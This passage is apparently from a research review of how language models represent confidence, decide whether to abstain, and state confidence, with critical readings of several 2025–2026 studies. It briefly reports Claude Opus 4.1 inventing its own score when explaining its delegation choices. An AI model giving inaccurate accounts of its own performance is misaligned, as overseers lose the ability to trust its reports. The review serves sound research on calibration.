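Name-driven errors made up 1% of responses about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. They were also much harder to distinguish from correct answers. Detection methods achieved AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on them, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. A signal that tracks recall is little help in detecting errors when the model recalls the wrong thing. But even for the most popular subjects, other errors were more than twice as common, at 34% of responses, so mistaken recognition can't explain most confabulation in this test.

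Models may also have a separate signal about the answer itself. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model answered rather than refused. One feature separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

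Unfamiliar names don't reliably make a model decline either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four post-trained models on invented subjects, so that any definite answer was a confabulation. How often the models answered depended on which of 15 relations the question was about, so the unfamiliar name alone didn't determine whether they declined. They confabulated more on relations where a simple, regular rule could connect the model's representations of subjects to its representations of answers, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The paper's hypothesis is that this regularity makes a plausible answer easy to generate.

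### Is declining the default in other models?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found what looks like the opposite order in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each response, they took the score of the most likely token for starting an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token for starting an abstention. They worked out how much each component contributed to this difference. Contributions in favour of answering built up through the first 80% of the network, even when the model went on to abstain. Contributions in favour of abstaining came late and were often too weak to outweigh them. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

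This doesn't directly contradict the Haiku results. The questions here were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or lacked the necessary text, not because they contained unfamiliar names. The method also counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores, so it could miss an early "can't answer" feature that works by influencing later layers.

The small model Qwen3-1.7B also seems to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave it 784 questions, and it declined 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events named a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it got about two thirds wrong and never declined. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Oscar for Best Actor. Kazei found no distinct feature for confabulation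 and suggests that the model confabulates when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact.

Kazei could make Qwen3 start a refusal every time by changing its activations, but only about a third of these openings became real refusals. Typing the opening words without changing the activations worked just as well. The reverse change turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact, so the change seems to control how a response opens rather than what the model has stored. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of refusal openings became real refusals when the change was larger than the activations. Ferrando and colleagues used changes of that size, so most of the refusals they counted in this model were probably real.

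*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) challenges their result most directly, using the chat version of the same Gemma model. From the fifth layer on, its probes perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones. One feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer.

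The choice of layer could explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues' feature is at layer 22, after the attention heads at layers 18 and 20 that fetch facts about the name. Ferrando and colleagues changed features in the middle layers, where they could still affect those heads. If so, the model uses the recognition signal at one stage, and later traces of it have little influence on the response.

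### What post-training adds

Haiku does not decline to answer outside the conversation format. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". Its default of declining therefore depends on the assistant format, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute this default to training that discourages the assistant from guessing.

Models seem to learn to recognise names during pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition features in Gemma models that had only been pretrained, using dictionaries built from those models. The same features affected how often the chat versions declined to answer. The simplest reading is that pretraining produces the recognition signal and post-training connects it to declining. Lindsey and colleagues similarly propose that pretraining produces separate features for many kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning links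 them to a general feature for harmful requests, which triggers refusal.

Galeone and colleagues also argue that the arrangement dates from pretraining. They found that the cosine similarity between a direction for detecting invented names and a direction for refusing was almost the same before instruction tuning (0.1197) as after it (0.1200). But they built both directions from the output weights of hand-picked words such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot". The match shows that tuning barely changed the relationship between those weights, which is little evidence of how the model recognises a name.

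Post-training may also affect how well the internal signal tracks what a model knows. Kazei found a much stronger signal of whether an answer would be right in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3's post-training taught the model to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on the other two. The three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that post-training caused the difference. Researchers could test this by following one model through its training and checking when the known-name features first begin to suppress its tendency to decline.

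## Whether models use their confidence when deciding to answer

A model could have a good measure of its own confidence and still not use it when deciding whether to answer. Recognising a name gives only a rough signal, and on most hard questions a model is somewhere between knowing the answer and guessing. A Google DeepMind study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), tested whether a model's degree of confidence determines whether it answers.

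Their account of the decision has two stages, and it borrows from research on people and animals. First the model forms a confidence C in its best answer. Then it compares C with a threshold T and tends to abstain if C is lower:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

When the model's confidence C equals the threshold T, it abstains half the time. A smaller τ makes the switch from abstaining to answering sharper. With a threshold of 70%, a model that is 80% confident abstains 12% of the time if τ is 5 points and 38% of the time if τ is 20 points.

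The experiment had four phases:

1. Forced answers: the models chose one of four options and could not abstain.
2. Free abstention: the same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining.
3. Steering: the researchers changed one model's activations to raise or lower its confidence.
4. Instructed thresholds: the prompt stated how confident the model had to be before answering.

### Forced answers and free abstention

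The 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The researchers turned each one into a choice between the right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after a temperature adjustment fitted on a separate 1,000 questions. They also had each model rate its answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They collected both measures before offering any way to abstain, so the chance to abstain could not have influenced either measure.

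The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for how well GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but a supplementary table gives 0.746 for the 1,000 questions of the first phase. The figures for the other three models differ similarly. The lower figures look more realistic, because token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a follow-up by the lead researcher, Kumaran (2026).

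Once the models could abstain, they did so at very different rates. The accuracies in the table come from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives accuracies of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those counts.

| Model | Right when forced | Right / wrong / abstained when free to abstain | Accuracy on answered questions | Confidence at which it abstains half the time |
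|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% / 13.4% / 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% / 31.2% / 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 13.8% / 4.2% / 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% / 16.1% / 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

Abstaining made GPT-4o's remaining answers only slightly more accurate. Per 1,000 questions, the model gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least as much as giving about one and a half right ones.

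To find out what drove the abstentions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with four kinds of predictor. One was GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase. The others were rival explanations:

- the difficulty of the question, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled;
- how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia;
- the topic and wording of the question, summarised in ten numbers.

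Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99 on whether GPT-4o abstained, about ten times that of any other predictor. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The fitted curve crossed 50% abstention at a confidence of about 77%, which the researchers call GPT-4o's implicit threshold. This estimate isn't firm, because the published coefficients for a regression on confidence alone give a crossing at about 56%.

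GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended on its confidence, but most of the variation in them remains unexplained. Although confidence was ten times stronger than the rival predictors, the regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction. Adding every rival raised it only to 0.139. Difficulty alone reached 0.019, so how often GPT-4o gets a question right was only weakly related to whether it abstained.

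The wording of the prompt also makes the abstentions hard to interpret. It included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one, and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. Option 5 was therefore closer to "none of the above" than to "I don't know", and Kadavath and colleagues had found that models handle "none of the above" badly. A model might choose it because it was sure of an answer that wasn't listed. The paper's example question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the option marked as correct is "Michael Sugeno". The recipient was Michio Sugeno, so a model that had learned the name exactly would have had some reason to choose option 5. The abstention rates and implicit thresholds probably reflect this prompt as much as any general policy the models have for abstaining.

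The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis. It abstained on only 4% of questions under the same prompt. Leaving it out was reasonable, since about 40 abstentions provided little data to model, but the claim that confidence predicted abstention "in every case" therefore covers only models that readily abstained.

The results so far could also arise without two stages. Option 5 was one of five possible outputs, so it gains probability when none of the four real options scores highly. This would produce much the same curve without the model comparing anything with a threshold.

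Kumaran's follow-up removes this competition. The model answers a question, later sees its answer, and decides whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". GPT-4o withheld 65.1% of its right answers to SimpleQA questions and 84.6% of its wrong ones. All four models tested withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both sets of questions, by 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. So models can make the decision as a separate step, though where the gap was smallest, they withheld right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

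### Steering Gemma's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention could arise because something else influences both. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change:

1. For questions that Gemma answered correctly in the second phase, they computed the gap between the probability of its best real option and the probability of option 5.
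2. They averaged the activations over 25 questions with a large gap and over 25 with a small one, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result was a high-confidence vector.
3. While Gemma worked on 500 other questions, they added the vector to its activations or subtracted it.

Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and on 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. The changes were at most 6% of the size of the activations, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues made to Gemma 2.

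The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how the steering worked. Steering might change Gemma's confidence by moving probability from option 5 to the real answers. Or it might leave confidence unchanged and shift the threshold, making Gemma more willing to answer at any given level of confidence. For each route, they estimated how much steering changed the confidence or threshold, and how strongly that quantity was associated with abstention when the other quantity and the steering strength were held constant. They multiplied the two estimates to get the effect that passed along the route. The change in confidence accounted for 67% of the total effect and the change in threshold for 26%. Controlling for question difficulty barely altered the result.

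The first of these figures is close to circular. Gemma outputs whichever of the five option numbers is most probable, so it abstains exactly when option 5 is more probable than the best real option. The supposed cause, a shift of probability between option 5 and the best real option, is nearly the same as the choice it is meant to explain. The vector has a related problem, because the researchers built it from the same probability gap. A vector that made the output "5" less likely for reasons unrelated to confidence would also have reduced abstention, and this would have appeared in the mediation analysis as an effect of confidence.

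A fairer test would build the vector from activations recorded before the model is offered the option to abstain. Kumaran did this in the follow-up with Gemma 4, using a direction related to the confidence the model states in words. Steering along it also changed whether Gemma later stood by its answers. This is better causal evidence because the vector was built without data on abstaining. However, stated confidence may measure something other than the chance of being right.

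Steering did little to make Gemma abstain on the questions it would have got wrong. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, it answered only 33.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was just 5.5 points higher, at 59.2%.

In a supplementary analysis, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict which questions Gemma would abstain on in the second phase. The probes used activations from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, recorded just before it answered. Token probabilities and stated confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers removed everything those two measures could explain, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controls for difficulty, topic and wording reduced this only to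 0.75. The corresponding test for correctness came out at chance, so the extra information wasn't hidden knowledge of which answers were right. Both measures of confidence therefore miss a large part of what decides whether Gemma abstains, and the researchers don't know what that part is.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be correct. If the estimate was above T%, the model was to give its answer. Otherwise, it was to output "5" to consult an all-knowing model. The researchers ran all 1,000 questions at each value of T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. If the two-stage account is right, changing T should change whether the model answers, and confidence from the first phase should still influence that decision.

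GPT-4o behaved roughly this way. It abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence and threshold had almost equal standardised effects (1.09 and 1.03), far larger than those of the rival explanations. Adding confidence to a regression that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. Each 10-point rise in the threshold made the answers it still gave about 1.1 points more accurate.

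However, GPT-4o did not follow the rule precisely. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time when the threshold was about 46%. By the same fitted formula, at 60% confidence it would abstain half the time at a threshold of only about 10%. If a model simply compared the two numbers, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold. It offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. DeepSeek was close to the ideal of 1, but it switched from answering to abstaining more gradually than the other three models.

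Gemma needed a different prompt because, with GPT-4o's wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way guarantees a large difference between low and high thresholds, so the strength of Gemma's response to the threshold isn't informative. The effect of confidence is more credible because the selection didn't depend on it, but it was small. Adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised Gemma's pseudo-R² from 0.342 to 0.368. With seven of the paraphrases, Gemma abstained on no more than 80% of questions even at a threshold of 100%, where it should have answered almost none.

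Models seem to respond even less when the prompt states a penalty for errors and leaves them to work out the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points barely changed how often models abstained.

### The Delegate Game

Animals can't rate their confidence, so psychologists let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have got wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapts this method to language models. Models can describe their confidence fluently, but they were trained on many human descriptions of confidence, so these descriptions may be imitation. Ackerman therefore tested for metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental states, by examining models' behavior.

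In the Delegate Game, a model plays with a simulated teammate:

1. The model first takes an ordinary test, which shows which questions it gets right.
2. The prompt for the game then shows 50 other questions and whether the teammate got each one right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or hands the question to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

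A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should hand those over. But it could also choose questions by how hard they look, so Ackerman controlled for surface cues such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The study tested 17 models, most of them released between early 2024 and August 2025, on factual and scientific questions in multiple-choice and short-answer form. After the controls, the correlation between getting a question right on the ordinary test and keeping it when playing the game was at most 0.3, so it accounted for at most about 9% of the remaining variation. Many models had correlations significantly above zero, but few did on all four sets of questions.

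Correctness is a crude measure of confidence because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities on the ordinary test. This was possible only for multiple-choice questions and for models that return token probabilities. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Some models were evidently acting on something related to their own uncertainty, and newer models generally did so more. Two of the newest models, GPT-5 without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1, did worse than this trend would suggest.

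The surface cues were often at least as strong as these signals. Models also misread some of them, as nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted handing over a question were associated with questions the model was good at. For example, several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

This result appears to conflict with the tenfold advantage of confidence in GPT-4o because the two studies compared confidence with different predictors. Kumaran and colleagues had no measure of how hard a question seems to the model or to people, and their summary of topic and wording kept only 23% of the variation in the embeddings it came from. Comparing confidence with weak predictors makes it look dominant. In both studies, confidence has a real effect but leaves most of the decision unexplained.

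A team could always match its better member by letting that member answer every question. When models chose when to delegate, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than that, by 5.4 points on one set of science questions and 8.6 points on SimpleQA. In most cases the team scored well below its better member.

Part of the trouble was that models delegated too little. Some rarely handed over a question even when the teammate had got all 50 right, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in nearly every condition. The context of the game also changed the models' answers. On questions they kept, their answers differed from those on the ordinary test nearly 30% of the time, so the uncertainty measured beforehand only partly matched their uncertainty during the game. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, it sometimes invented its own score, claiming 22% in one explanation and 64%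 in others. It also once kept a question it had just said it couldn't answer with confidence.

The Delegate Game shares a weakness with the free-abstention test. The model could output either an answer or a token for delegating, so a high probability on one answer could make delegation less likely even if the model never assessed its confidence. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first decided only whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. In selected models that had done well in the main game, the correlations shrank but generally remained.

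Post-training may also have taught some models which kinds of question they are good at, a possibility that Ackerman acknowledges and that is harder to exclude. Those models could use that general knowledge without using any signal about the specific question. Success on obscure factual questions makes this less likely, because developers probably didn't train models on how well they answer such questions.

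### The Second Chance Game

To choose what to delegate, a model needs some idea of whether its answer will be right, but it doesn't need to know what the answer will be. The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can use knowledge of its own answer. The prompt repeats a question from the ordinary test, states that the model's earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing the earlier answer. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then avoid that answer.

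Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, telling the model that its earlier response had been lost and asking it to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers over this neutral version, divided by the largest increase possible. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

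A model could also raise its score without any knowledge of its earlier answer, and Ackerman tested three such strategies on models that return token probabilities:

- Choosing at random would give chance accuracy on questions the model had first got wrong. All the models with raised scores did better than chance.
- Choosing an implausible option would not favour the model's original second choice. Most models did favour it, though for several Ackerman could not rule this strategy out.
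- Adding noise would spread the probabilities more widely than on the ordinary test. This happened in Grok 3, Qwen 3 and some versions of Gemini.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Ackerman suspects that the ability depends on post-training, since these models come from one company and are not uniformly the strongest in the study. The ability also seems separate from judging confidence, because different models did well in the two games. When delegating short-answer questions, Grok 3 volunteered the answer it would have given, and on factual questions that answer often matched its original one. Yet it did not change its answers more often on the same sets in the Second Chance Game.

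These models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain, which fits poorly with the idea that they foresee their answers. A person who could do so would have most trouble avoiding an old answer when unsure what it had been. A simpler mechanism would explain the result. If the instruction to answer differently lowers the probability of whichever option is leading, the second choice will overtake it only if the two were close. That would also explain why models so often switched to their original second choice. Such a mechanism is a form of self-monitoring, because it has to respond to which option is leading, but it is much more limited than predicting an answer and deliberately choosing another.

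## What a stated confidence number measures

Someone using a chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities or its activations. If the model gives Adam Kalai's birthday as "15 June, 80% sure", the 80% is the only measure of confidence the user has. The natural reading is that about 80% of such answers are right, though the number could instead depend on how familiar the name is or how likely the model is to stand by the date. Three studies from 2026 address this question, but Kumaran led all of them, so they don't confirm one another independently.

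### Stored while answering, or worked out on request?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two accounts of when a model computes its confidence. In the first, the model computes it only when asked, using the question and its answer. In the second, the model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The prompt showed Gemma a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence, without reasoning first, by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). These ratings were fairly good, with a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

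The test works because a token's activations can depend on earlier text but never on later text. The newline after the answer comes before the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the request. The researchers intervened at this newline, at the final colon of the prompt (where Gemma produces its rating) and, as a control, at the token just after the newline.

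1. Steering: they added or subtracted a high-confidence vector, like the one in the abstention experiment, at one token. At the newline, this raised or lowered the rating most in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35.
2. Patching: they overwrote the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which dropped high ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the newline, in a single layer, brought back part of the rating.
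3. Swapping: they copied the newline's activations from one question into another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings showed how much disruption to expect from foreign activations alone.
4. Blocking attention: they stopped chosen tokens from reading others, to trace the route from the answer to the rating.

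The first three interventions had no such effect at the control token. Swapping gives the clearest evidence of a stored confidence signal, because the question and answer in the prompt stay the same and only the donor's confidence changes.

The main blocking test used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's access to the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its access to the question or the answer changed about 10%, no more than in the control condition. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline, then to the colon.

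However, almost four fifths of the ratings were unchanged even under the most effective block. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the path from newline to colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the signal travelled indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens in between, and they describe storage as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Some of those tokens are part of the request itself and could also have received information from the answer, so blocking only the colon can't rule out an evaluation that begins after the request.

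It is also unclear whether Gemma evaluates its answers in ordinary use. The prompt began by introducing a question and an answer that the model had given before, so the text before the newline already suggested that the answer would be reviewed. The experiments show that the signal forms before the request for a rating, but not that it forms whenever Gemma answers a question.

The newline played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and MMLU questions, and when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping again pointed to the position after the answer. But disrupting that position alone had little visible effect, apparently because tokens throughout the reasoning also carried the signal.

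### How much token probabilities explain

The answer's token probabilities predict Gemma's confidence rating poorly, which suggests that the rating doesn't merely restate them. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Another analysis in the paper puts the share readable from the newline at about 75%, which is hard to reconcile with 38%, but both figures are far above 10%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where Gemma produces its first token, did not affect the rating. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that token probabilities only partly explained stated confidence.

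Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a probe on thousands of activations can pick up the topic or type of question, which six summaries of token probability cannot. Those summaries also cover only one wording of the answer, so they miss the probability the model gives to paraphrases.

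The rating, though a richer evaluation, was no better at detecting errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the rating. Much of the information that the rating adds to the token probabilities must therefore be about something other than whether the answer is right.

### Commitment or correctness?

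Kumaran's follow-up suggests what that might be. In it, a model answers a question and later decides whether to pass the answer on. Between the two steps, the model rates its confidence, once with the ten phrases and once as a number from 0 to 100. The prompts for the ratings don't mention the later decision.

Each cell below gives two AUROCs for a measure of confidence, both computed on the same questions. The first shows how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second how well it separates answers the model gave from those it withheld. All four models answered without reasoning first.

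| Model and questions | Ten phrases | Number from 0 to 100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
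| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.67 |

The phrases predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight rows, and the number did so in six. The two exceptions are Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where the number predicted neither. Gemma 4 gave 100 in 292 of its 296 valid responses on that benchmark.

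Token probability was the best predictor of correctness in every row. But in most rows it predicted the decision about as well as it predicted correctness, so its pattern was not the reverse of stated confidence's. In two rows, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, it predicted the decision better than correctness, by 0.10 or more. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, it predicted the decision as well as the stated number did.

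The prompt for deciding whether to withhold an answer included the earlier experiment's warning that some questions had no correct option. Without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the four models' stated confidence was still generally more closely related to the decision than to whether the answer was correct.

### Readiness to commit or a poor estimate?

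A model's confidence rating could predict its decision better than it predicts the truth and still be an estimate of the truth. Similarly, a forecaster who often misreads the clouds might carry an umbrella whenever she puts the chance of rain above 50%. Her forecasts would still be estimates of the chance of rain, even though they would predict rain badly and predict perfectly whether she carries an umbrella.

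Kumaran tried to separate the two possibilities by using a linear regression to remove the part of each rating that token probability could predict. He argues that if the rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. For the phrases, the remainder predicted the decision in all eight rows, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When he instead removed from token probability the part that the phrases could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

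The result was weaker for some models than the medians suggest. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, only 17% of the phrases' above-chance power to predict the decision remained after the subtraction. On MMLU-Pro, what remained of the phrases still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly for Gemma 3 (0.575), as did what remained of the stated confidence number for Qwen (0.586).

The argument also assumes that the noise enters only when the model states its rating. If the model's internal estimate is wrong, the same error will affect both the rating and the decision, as it does for the forecaster. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. So the analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something that has little to do with being right, but it doesn't show whether the shared part is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of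 correctness.

In response to a related objection, Kumaran argues that the remainder cannot be extra evidence about the truth because it sometimes did worse than chance, with lower values going with more correct answers. But the subtraction alone can produce such reversals. Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro were nearly all 100, and subtracting a prediction based on token probability from a constant reverses the token probability's ranking of the answers. The remainder's AUROCs there were 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for the decision, almost exactly 1 minus the token probability's 0.79 and 0.82. The phrases may have a milder form of this problem wherever the ratings bunch near the top of the scale.

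### The commitment direction in Gemma

Kumaran then looked for the decision in Gemma's activations. He trained two probes on activations at the token directly after the answer, before Gemma had seen the prompt for the decision. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether Gemma would later stand by it. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66 in Gemma 4 and 0.64 in Gemma 3, while the decision probe reached 0.94 in Gemma 4 and 0.95 in Gemma 3.

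The decision probe for Gemma 4 reached only 0.68 at the last token of the question, so most of the signal appears after the model has an answer to evaluate. The signal is also nearly binary. Gemma 4's answers formed two clusters along the probe's direction, containing 84.3% and 15.7% of the total, and the model then passed 84.7% of its answers to the user and withheld 15.3%.

The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means no overlap. If Gemma's decision depended mainly on the information that the correctness probe detects, the directions should overlap. But a value near 0 is weak evidence of separation, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The correctness probes also detect correctness poorly,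 so their directions are imprecise, which pulls the measured similarity towards 0.

The steering vectors for the two kinds of confidence overlapped more. The vector for the phrases and the vector for token probability had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. They overlapped too much in Gemma 3 to be steered separately. In Gemma 4 they could be steered separately, and the part of each vector that was independent of the other still changed how often the model withheld answers.

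Researchers outside this group have also found a separation. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence were at right angles in three open models across four datasets.

### Token scores and the ideal observer

Kumaran interprets token probability as a measure of the evidence for an answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* by comparing token scores with statistical decision confidence, a standard from neuroscience. Their test did not involve the confidence number a model states.

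The standard describes an ideal observer choosing between two options, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the true difference, positive when the right-hand patch has more contrast. The observer only has access to a noisy version of it:

d = Δ + ε

The sign of d determines the choice. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct given d, and it rises with the size of d. For the models, the researchers used the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens in place of d, and checked for four patterns:

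1. The model chooses an option more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. The score difference changes steadily with the evidence.
3. Among equally hard images, a larger score difference goes with more correct choices.
4. As the images get easier, the score difference grows on correct choices and shrinks on errors.

The last pattern follows from the arithmetic. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then as Δ increases from 0.5 to 2, the average size of d rises from 1.01 to 2.06 on correct choices but falls from 0.64 to 0.37 on errors. When an observer gets an easy case wrong, the noise has outweighed strong evidence, usually by a small margin.

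A model gives the same scores every time it sees the same image, so the researchers introduced noise by generating many images with the same Δ but different irrelevant details, such as the exact texture of the patches. Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four patterns when judging contrast, size and shape. In the contrast task, the slope of the score difference against the strength of the evidence was +8.08 on correct choices and −1.11 on errors. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 showed the patterns that test for such an evidence variable, except that Gemma 3's score difference in the contrast task stayed flat on errors when it should have fallen. The researchers dropped Gemma 4's size task because the model's accuracy was near chance.

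The patterns also held when the models had to draw on memory. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time when asked which of two cities has more people, but among pairs with similar population ratios, it was more often right when the score difference was larger. The fourth pattern also appeared. On questions about blurred pictures of several objects, the third pattern held but the fourth did not. For wrong answers, the score difference stayed flat or rose slightly as the pictures became clearer. The researchers draw no conclusion from this case because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no clear ideal-observer prediction to test.

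So in simple choices, token scores behave like the ideal observer's evidence. This does not show that they are probabilities of being right, because an observer who ignored the evidence's reliability would produce the same four patterns, and the experiments did not vary reliability separately from strength.

In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues told Qwen to withhold an answer about contrast if it thought the chance of being correct was below 60%. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. They call this near-optimal because Qwen mostly withheld the answers with the smallest score differences, agreeing with an ideal ranking on 91.6% of trials. Withholding the same share of answers at random would already produce about 78% agreement. Qwen chose sensibly which answers to keep, but it kept far too few for a 60% threshold.

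### A report of belief?

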